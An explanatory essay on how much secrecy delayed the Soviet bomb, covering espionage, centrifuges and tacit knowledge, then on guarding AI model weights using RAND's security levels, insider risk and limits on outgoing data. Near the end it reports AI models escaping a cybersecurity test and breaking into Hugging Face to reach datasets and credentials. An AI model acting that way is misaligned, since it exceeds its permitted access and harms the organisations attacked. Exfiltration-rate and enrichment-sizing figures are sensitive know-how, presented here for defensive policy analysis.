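| How the implosion bomb works | By October 1945 | 1951 in outline, at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg |

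The second row shows how much it can help to learn that a problem has a solution. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with the uranium mixed evenly through the graphite or heavy water. They correctly calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. When they heard in 1943 that the Americans and British were working with ordinary uranium, they reconsidered and almost immediately found the right arrangement themselves, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice.

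### How much time the spying saved

The usual estimate is that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The higher figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes. According to Ord, it rests mainly on the 29 months between March 1943, when the Soviets learned about plutonium, and August 1945, when they could have read about it in the Smyth Report. But the Soviet project in 1943 had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, so learning about plutonium 29 months earlier could not have sped it up by 29 months. The estimate also depends on the Smyth Report having been published. If Groves had published nothing, espionage would have made a bigger difference.

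An essay by a Los Alamos veteran, published by the Hoover Institution about half a century later, gives a much wider range of "maybe by three years, maybe by twenty years". It argues that the Soviet state punished failure so heavily that scientists could take risks only when they had information pointing to success. That explains well why they copied the American bomb first, but it is weak support for a figure of twenty years, which would put the first Soviet test in 1969. Soviet scientists had tested a lighter and more powerful fission bomb of their own design by 1951, and a true hydrogen bomb by 1955. Edward Teller, a leading figure in the American hydrogen bomb programme, says in an interview in the National Security Archive that Fuchs was "very helpful" to the early Soviet atomic bomb but could not have helped with the hydrogen bomb. A country able to do that work by itself would surely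 have built a fission bomb long before 1969.

It is hard to say exactly how much time the stolen papers saved the Soviets, because they only partly trusted the papers and, as Wellerstein notes, redid all the work independently. They knew from the papers which experiments were worth doing, but there is no record of the dead ends they would otherwise have explored. Producing fissile material was also most of the work, and if that determined when the bomb was ready, having a design earlier would not have let them finish sooner.

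American forecasts of how soon other countries could build a bomb offer another way to judge what secrecy achieved, because the forecasters didn't know about the spying. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientists and industry could catch up in three or four years. In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago wrote in the Franck Report that Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years. They also argued that peacetime secrecy would be futile (Wellerstein 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*). Groves said it could take as long as twenty years. As late as July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

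The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, about when Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists had predicted, although one physicist recalled to the broadcaster WGBH that it was "much earlier than anyone predicted". Their forecasts were a little lucky, because if spying saved the Soviets one to two years, they would have needed five or six without it. That is longer than Bush and Conant expected, but far less than Groves did. Groves's mistake had more to do with ore supplies than with secrecy. He was buying up the world's uranium and thorium ore, and Wellerstein says he considered this even more important to an American monopoly than keeping secrets.

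### Tests of whether a design can stay secret

By the 1960s the American government wanted to know how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear bomb without spies. In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next. The laboratory hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. It asked them to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified information and basic computing and technical support. They finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The published summary is heavily censored, but the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible.

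This is strong evidence that secrecy about designs no longer stopped any country with a few good physicists from designing a bomb. It is weaker evidence about the 1940s, because the three men knew from the start that a bomb was possible and that implosion worked, and they could draw on two decades of published nuclear physics. They also didn't have to build anything.

Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips, who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976, is a more famous but weaker example. The government classified his work, and Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, treat it as a demonstration of how easy such a design is. But according to Inference, Bethe looked at the design and dismissed it as worthless, and the classification doesn't show that it would have worked.

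A 1979 court case tested the secrecy surrounding the hydrogen bomb. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* that claimed to explain the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, with some reluctance.

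The injunction bound only *The Progressive*. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter setting out similar ideas by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published its article in November. By suing, the government had also revealed that Morland's ideas were at least partly right.

Secrecy had kept the principle of the hydrogen bomb from the general public for more than 25 years. But the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, so the governments most capable of using the secret already had it. Publication did not lead to a rush of new hydrogen bombs, because readers of *The Progressive* had no fissile material. Zhang and Henderson expect the same difficulty with AI models, which may be able to combine public facts, as Morland did, for anyone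 who asks. They suggest that governments might do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon than on the information.

### What secrecy delayed

In the late 1940s many scientists said that the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it worked, and that Hiroshima had revealed this. Wellerstein thinks they were right if the purpose of secrecy was a permanent American monopoly, since secrecy can't hide facts of nature from other countries' physicists, who can study the same atoms. Groves and the better-informed generals had the more modest aim of making the weapon slower and more expensive to get. They thought a bomb depended on countless tricks of the trade that a newcomer would have to reinvent if they were kept secret. Wellerstein sees some merit in both arguments.

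Secrecy had some success by Groves's standard. Germany and Japan seem to have learned little about the American work, and the Germans apparently never realised that a uranium bomb must use fast neutrons, which the Americans had to learn from the British. Soviet physicists got the idea of plutonium almost three years after the Americans did. Spies then undid most of the advantage. If the usual estimate is right, complete secrecy about methods and designs would have delayed the Soviet Union by another year or two. A country without good spies might have been delayed longer, at least until the same information appeared in the public literature.

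Secrecy also harmed the United States. In 1941 Britain sent it the MAUD report, which explained why a bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, head of the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The British programme eventually sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to find out why nobody had replied. Ord observes that Moscow, which had a summary from its spy John Cairncross that September, may have learned what was in the report slightly before the American scientists did. After the war, the United States classified its research on controlled fusion power. The Inference reviewer recalls that when the Americans and Soviets presented their work at a conference in Geneva in 1958, the Americans had more to learn from the Soviets than to teach them.

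In *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein concludes that nuclear weapons should have been technically easy to control, even if secrets leaked, because the plants that make the fissile material are so large. Control proved difficult because governments could not agree on it, and he doubts that technical measures can make up for that lack of agreement. Producing the material delayed the Soviet Union longer than obtaining the design did. Its scientists had a detailed description of the implosion bomb by October 1945 but did not have enough plutonium to build one until 1949.

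## What fissile material, industry and practised skill added to the delay

How much secrecy contributed to the Soviet delay depends on why fissile material was so hard to get. Secrecy mattered little if the difficulty was the industrial scale required, but it mattered more than the four-year delay suggests if a newcomer with the right know-how could have made the material cheaply.

Ord sets out in a diagram what a country needed to build a wartime bomb. Every route began with natural uranium and required the ideas of fission and the chain reaction, a major political commitment, and a programme to develop the weapon. The country could use either uranium-235, separated by any of several methods, or plutonium, made in a reactor that used graphite or heavy water.

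The diagram has no timings, but adding them helps to identify which secrets are worth keeping. If a country works on the material and the design at the same time, it has a bomb when it finishes the slower of the two:

time to a bomb = the larger of (time to make the material, time to work out the design)

Suppose a country needs four years to make the fissile material and could work out the design by itself in three. Stealing the design would save it no time, but stealing a faster way to make the material would bring the bomb forward. This reasoning is only approximate, because designers need some of the material for experiments. Los Alamos didn't learn that a plutonium gun wouldn't work until 1944, when it could test plutonium from a reactor. But the reasoning suggests that the most valuable information the Soviet spies delivered was the 1943 news about reactors and plutonium, rather than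 the more famous description of the implosion bomb.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The American programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of the war. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, and that June the project employed about 125,000 people. Ord gives this breakdown of the costs:

| Part of the work | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Separating uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge | 51% |
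| Other spending at Oak Ridge | 9% |
| Making plutonium at Hanford | 20% |
| Special operating materials and heavy water | 6% |
| Los Alamos and other research and development | 8% |
| Bombers, training and government overhead | 6% |

Ord attributes about 60 per cent of the budget to isotope separation, though that figure covers the whole Oak Ridge site. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, came to 8 per cent.

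Early forecasters misjudged the industrial effort a bomb would need far more than the physics. Britain's MAUD report of 1941 predicted the power of a uranium bomb to within a factor of about four. But it estimated that a plant able to supply ten such bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much.

But the 8 per cent understates what knowledge was worth. The Americans paid for several separation methods and two kinds of bomb because they didn't know which would work. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A follower who knew this could build only the plutonium plants and save about three-quarters of what the Americans spent on the two routes. Money is also a poor measure of how scarce good physicists were. By one estimate 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the project, and Ord doubts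 that any country could have found many more of the best ones during the war.

A rich country could afford the whole programme, which cost about as much as nine days of American war spending. The cost was a much higher barrier for the Soviet Union, which the war had devastated, and higher still for a small state.

### The attempt to corner the world's uranium

Every route to a bomb began with uranium, so Groves's plan to buy up the ore could hinder all of them. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. In 1943 the Soviet project had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, reckoned that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. The lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying is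 also about a year.

Control of the ore could only have worked for a while, because low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolise. Stolen knowledge made that control less effective even sooner. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium. Heavy water then looked promising, because a heavy-water reactor needs only one or two tonnes of uranium, about as much as they had, and they began building heavy-water plants that year. Plutonium also offered them a way to avoid isotope separation, the most expensive step for the Americans.

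The theft did not end the Soviets' uranium shortage. Making plutonium bombs required less industrial plant than making uranium bombs, but more ore. The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium to make several bombs, compared with about 10 tonnes for each uranium bomb. Still, the controls on ore and on information clearly supported each other. While the Soviets believed that reactors needed enriched uranium, the couple of tonnes of uranium they had were almost useless to them. After they learned that reactors could run on natural uranium, the ore shortage still held them back.

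### Centrifuges

The wartime separation plants were enormous partly because nobody had found a better method. Centrifuges were the obvious option, but American, British and Soviet teams had all tried them and given up. After the war, small groups in the Soviet Union and the United States got them to work, and Ord puts their efficiency at about 50 times that of other methods. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, credits the breakthrough to prisoners of war in the Soviet Union, including the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe. They balanced the spinning rotor on the tip of a needle, which nearly eliminated friction, and used loose bearings that let it wobble slightly without shaking itself apart. They did so without using special materials or discovering any great secret.

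Ord thinks the wartime teams failed because they settled too early on one basic design and only tinkered with it. If so, a few pages of engineering advice in 1942 might have saved the Americans much of what they spent at Oak Ridge. Fissile material was a bottleneck, and the lack of this knowledge made it much worse.

Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, makes the most thorough case against relying on the difficulty of enrichment. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and that a secret plant would be extremely hard to find. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, cites his estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one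 bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, cost as little as $20 million and run on one diesel generator, whereas wartime enrichment at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

The size of an enrichment plant depends heavily on the quality of its centrifuges. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and it takes roughly 200 units to make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. The 25 kilograms that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb therefore take about 5,000 units. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, early commercial centrifuges produced one unit a year or less, while the best carbon-fibre models approach 100. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year therefore takes around 50 of the best machines or at least 5,000 early ones, and a newcomer would start much nearer to 5,000.

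Early press reports greatly exaggerated what the centrifuge could do. Time's *Atoms at Retail* repeated Zippe's claim that a $1,000 machine would produce about a pound of uranium-235 a year, which would have taken some 90 units if the uranium was weapons-grade. American officials were still worried enough to lobby the West German government about the work.

Kemp's historical evidence is better. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier was once real but gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. Many of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon, so his count is stronger evidence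 that a state can develop centrifuges than that it can quickly make bomb material in secret. Kemp also accepts that a government still has to know how to run a research programme, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed because they lacked this knowledge.

Uranium enrichment became easier once someone found a cheaper process, so even if the need for computing power delays AI as the need for fissile material delayed the bomb, that barrier may also weaken.

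### What the Khan network could and couldn't sell

Some countries bought the technology instead of developing it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. His network later sold designs and parts abroad. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Buyers paid for the designs, so keeping them secret had been of some use. Export controls had also been of some use, because the network had to supply parts as well as drawings.

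Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, including the machinery to shape the uranium or plutonium. Libya still never assembled it, and Dennis can't see who there would have been able to use it. Some of the equipment ended up at Oak Ridge.

Pakistan's case is more surprising, because it may have had both a proven design and the material for a bomb and still had years of work to do. According to press reports based on Khan's own account, China gave it bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis finds that this made little difference to the speed of its programme. Part of the reason may be that Pakistan wanted to supply its own arsenal, and uranium for two bombs would not let it do that. But Dennis thinks it also had to learn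 for itself the skills that had gone into the Chinese bomb.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

Such skills are tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully put into words, like how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb-building depends heavily on it. They conclude that states could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skills would be lost as the people who had them died, and a later government would have to reinvent much of the work even if it had all the documents.

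Their best evidence is how badly physicists underestimated the work at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because building the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. No existing gun could fire two pieces of uranium together fast enough and still fit in a bomber. The staff also had to learn to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, and to shape plutonium, which nobody had worked with before. Their early work on implosion was too mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, supplied the intuition they lacked.

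MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it, and relied on judgement for the rest. One tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but found he couldn't. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

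In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi also point out that the Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American implosion bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent several scientists to Los Alamos, but it still met many practical problems and ended up with a noticeably different design. Dennis adds that when the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One of the explosions was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device.

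This evidence shows that tacit knowledge mattered, but not how much delay the lack of it caused. In their four years, the Soviets had to build an entire plutonium industry, and the British also had to produce their own plutonium. Dennis observes that Britain had Klaus Fuchs in person while the Soviets had only his papers. If tacit knowledge were decisive, Britain should have had the advantage, yet the Soviets tested three years earlier. Britain started later, but it still needed more than five years from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb. The Livermore failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the designers were deliberately trying new materials and techniques.

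The interviews are mostly about advanced weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that designers found "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel strengthens a fission explosion, hardest to predict. A country building its first bomb can leave boosting out. The designers also faced a possible ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress what computers couldn't do.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a newcomer knows from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is, that it can learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and that there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb, as South Africa's short cuts suggest. Equipment can replace skill too. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a few technicians with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that any laboratory can buy. But Iraq bought a great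 deal of equipment and still needed time to learn to use it.

Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge makes early failures more likely and a programme slower and more expensive, but won't stop a determined state, seems about right. Fully uninventing nuclear weapons would take much more than losing the skill to make them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats that loss as one part of dismantling a whole system, along with its materials and institutions.

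### Why most capable countries stopped

A lack of industry or skill can't explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons, because many more could have built them. In early 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave Kennedy a secret study naming eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years, which Asterisk lists as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By 1973 only China and Israel had built one. India tested a device the next year and South Africa built its warheads later, but the other four never built any. The British politician Denis Healey had written in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build the bomb once it was physically able to, but he was generalising from only the three countries that had it at the time.

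Alliances removed much of the reason to want a bomb. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without one, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then gave countries a way to assure their neighbours that they would not build one. States that had not tested a nuclear weapon promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a vague promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

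The treaty was weak at first. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries drew up a list of equipment that they would sell only under inspection and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Treaty membership rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired the bomb, and South Africa gave it up.

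The need for fissile material also added to the delay because other governments could detect its production. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, while enrichment and reprocessing usually need large plants or give off detectable traces. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. A government that discovers a plant years before its owner has a bomb has time to offer a security guarantee, impose sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States later struck Iranian nuclear sites.

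Detection has often failed, though. IAEA inspectors originally checked only the sites that governments declared, and they largely missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. That failure led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but applies only to the 140 or so states that have accepted it. Allison and Herzog think monitoring kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War. This is hard to reconcile with Kemp's view that centrifuge plants are easy to hide, unless most governments were not trying to hide one. The number of countries that could have built weapons but did not suggests that most were not trying.

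Asterisk suggests that a shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more than guarantees, controls and pressure. This is hard to test because many countries that observed the norm also had a powerful ally or feared sanctions. Sanctions have a mixed record against governments already determined to build a bomb, such as North Korea's, and may work mainly by discouraging others from starting.

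### How much of the delay secrecy explains

Spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If that is right, perfect secrecy would have lengthened its wait from four years to five or six, and would have accounted for between a fifth and a third of the total. Because the spies succeeded, secrecy accounted for a smaller share, and the Soviet Union spent most of the four years finding uranium, building plants and learning to run them.

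British scientists had worked inside the American project, so Britain knew far more than any outsider. It still took more than five years to build a bomb, although the United States slowed it somewhat by cutting off cooperation in 1946. Any country without a nuclear industry would have faced a delay of several years even with excellent information.

Secrecy about which production methods worked probably mattered more than secrecy about weapon designs. Design secrecy had lost most of its value by the time of the Nth Country Experiment. Centrifuge know-how stayed valuable for longer, as Khan's customers showed, although other countries developed centrifuges themselves.

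By Asterisk's count, about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a precaution. Secrecy is not what stops them from building one, and publishing every remaining design would probably persuade few of their governments to do so.

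## How well model weights can be guarded against theft

After Soviet spies stole a bomb design, their country still needed years of industrial work to build a bomb, but a thief who copies a model's weights has hardly any work left to do. The thief avoids the expense of training, as Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's main study of the problem, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, before counting staff and infrastructure, while running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes the developer's controls, because nobody monitors what he asks and he can train away the model's refusals. He may have to work out the model's architecture (how its layers fit together),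 but he can sometimes infer it from the weights.

A developer earns money from a model only while its weights are in the memory of the machines that answer customers, so it can't lock them away. Other copies may be in use for training, research or the company's own work, or on a large customer's premises, and the company has to guard every copy.

A thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place. The owner learns of the theft only by catching the copying or by seeing the model turn up somewhere else, and recovering one stolen copy doesn't prove that there are no others. With a stolen warhead, guards can discover the loss by counting, and recovering the warhead ends the theft.

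The defender has two advantages. The file of weights is very large, and hardly anyone needs to read it. Customers need only the model's answers, and most researchers need only to run or adjust the model.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of the problem starts from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which tried to work out what protection is needed against each kind of attacker. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software and using stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the great majority of these methods against real targets. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class.

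| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access for selected employees only, with a log; two-step login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; testing by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and the company's own staff | No direct reading of the whole file; two independent layers of defence |
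| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The lists grow quickly because strength in one place doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if someone leaves a less protected copy on a test server.

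RAND proposes layered defenses against attackers who know of software flaws that nobody else has found. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting through any single layer, two layers would reduce the chance to one in a hundred, and four to one in ten thousand. This is true only if the layers fail independently, and an administrator who controls several of them could undo the benefit.

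The evidence for the upper security levels is weaker than for the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed completely about the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

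Work since then has gone furthest on SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns that level into 262 specific controls, adapted from a standard American government catalogue. They cover 31 highly feasible attack methods, and RAND designed them so that a company could put them in place within six to twelve months. That is quick for a security programme but slow compared with AI development. If closed models lead open ones by about six months, a company that starts work on SL3 when it finishes a model may not be ready until open models have caught up, so it would have to start before training.

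SL5 is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first version published in May, aims for security that could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The task force behind it involves more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. According to a staff profile at the research programme MATS, the team is building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers and hopes to reach actual SL5 by 2028.

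### How many people can touch the weights

Fuchs and Hall spied on Los Alamos while working there, and AI companies face the same risk from insiders. Nevo imagines a company where 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not.

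The same calculation shows how much the obvious remedies would help. If only 20 people have access, the chance of a leak falls to about a third. If 50 people have access but any copying requires two of them to act together, the chance that at least two are willing is about 26 per cent, and they would still have to find each other. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, though a shared grievance could make several people willing at once. Even so, it shows why a high level of trust in each person isn't enough when the group is large.

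RAND's SL3 benchmark is designed to let people work on a model without being able to read its weights. Most would use a small set of approved functions, such as sending in text and getting an answer, or sending in corrections for the system to apply. Researchers who need to run their own programs on the weights could do so on a machine that releases only a little data. A few could work freely in a sealed room with no outside connection and no electronic devices allowed in or out. RAND suggests that at most 100 people have access to the restricted machine, 50 to the sealed room, and 20 to the means of copying the weights.

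Many existing tools for debugging and studying models don't fit any of these arrangements, because they give the user the full weights. RAND's experts disagreed more about how far to limit access than about most other questions. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Limiting how fast the file can leave

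Model weights take up so much space that limiting a data centre's outgoing data can slow their theft, a defence that doesn't work for something as small as an encryption key. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Copying it out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.3 hours. If the data centre limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, copying it takes 1,050 days, or nearly three years.

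The thief may not need the whole file, though. A model usually still works well with its weights rounded to four bits each, which halves this file. Many models also consist of partly separate sections, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. SL4 also has a tighter limit, with a suggested maximum of about 5 per cent of the file's size leaving in a year through all connections combined.

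| What the thief needs | At one gigabit per second | At one gigabyte per day | At 5% of the full file per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file (1,050 GB) | 2.3 hours | 2.9 years | 20 years |
| Weights rounded to four bits (525 GB) | 1.2 hours | 1.4 years | 10 years |
| A tenth of the file (105 GB) | 14 minutes | 3.5 months | 2 years |

On RAND's cautious assumption, stealing the weights under the limit of one gigabyte a day would take three and a half months rather than three years. That is less time than a strong rival would need to train its own model, but the limit still helps because the thief has to keep sending data throughout, which gives the company's monitoring months to detect the theft. The limit also has to be physical, such as a cable that can't carry more, because an attacker who has taken over the software can switch off a software limit.

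RAND's experts had a heated debate about whether such limits are practical, and a rough calculation suggests why. A thousand-token answer is roughly four kilobytes of text, so a limit of one gigabyte a day allows about 250,000 answers, which is plenty for a research group but far too few for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A developer could spread its service over many installations, each with its own limit, but a thief who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

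RAND proposes that researchers' experiments should release less than 1 per cent of the file's size a year, but also suggests allowing as many as 50 people one gigabyte a month each. For the model in the example, those allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 57 per cent of the file, so the overall cap would have to take priority over the individual allowances.

None of this stops someone from walking out with a disk, so the same benchmarks also call for guards, searches and disabled ports.

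### Defences that depend on obscurity

A developer could publish the design of most of these defences without weakening them. A cable that carries only one gigabyte a day slows down even a thief who knows the limit. Encryption, two-person approval and guarded doors also keep working when the attacker has read about them. RAND in effect applies Kerckhoffs's test at SL3, where the company gives its design and code to the outside experts it hires to attack its system. Publicity can even help. At SL3, RAND also asks companies to tell employees that they monitor use of the weights, because this may deter theft.

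A few measures do depend on the attacker's ignorance. One is the honeypot, a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open, so opening it sets off an alarm. It works only on an attacker who can't tell it from the real thing, and RAND notes that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. At SL4, RAND adds monitoring systems that most employees can't see or read about, and tells companies to treat details of how they protect the weights as sensitive. A company can also place secret text before each user's question to limit the user's control over the answer. The company changes the text now and then, and whenever someone discovers it, so the text is more like a key than a hidden design.

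These measures are a reasonable use of obscurity because they only supplement the others. But if a company keeps its defences secret, a government or customer can't judge its claim to have reached SL4 unless the company lets trusted outsiders check.

### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. The first was LLaMA, whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared online in compressed form, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the developer had given out copies and lost control of them, so the leak didn't require anyone to break into the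 developer's computers.

Stealing code or ideas is different from stealing weights. RAND's examples include the hackers who reached Google's source code, according to a 2010 report, and the Lapsus$ group, which took source code from Microsoft in 2022. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Carelessness can expose as much as hacking. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally left 38 terabytes of confidential data open to outsiders, as much data as 36 copies of the model in the example above.

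The AI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reached internal datasets and company credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. Attacks by AI matter for all of RAND's security levels, because the levels rest on judgements made in 2024 about what each class of attacker can do. IFP, an American think tank, expects AI to make less well-funded attackers steadily more capable, according to its proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. If IFP is right, a system built to SL3 in 2024 may no longer keep out the criminals it was designed to stop.

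A short list of public cases is poor evidence that thefts are rare. Several of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, Russian hackers hid a backdoor in a routine software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They used it against more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. Someone who copied model weights undetected would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

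### What developers say about their own security

Developers have said more about which attackers they hope to stop than about whether they can stop them. In a 2023 VentureBeat article, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that outsiders could use its most capable models only through its own service, so the weights and source code "remain controlled". This guards well against the kind of leak Meta suffered, but not against a hacker inside the company's network. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for states.

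Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, describes the whole industry similarly in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He writes that some companies admit they can't yet keep out sophisticated state attackers and are working towards doing so, while others don't aim to.

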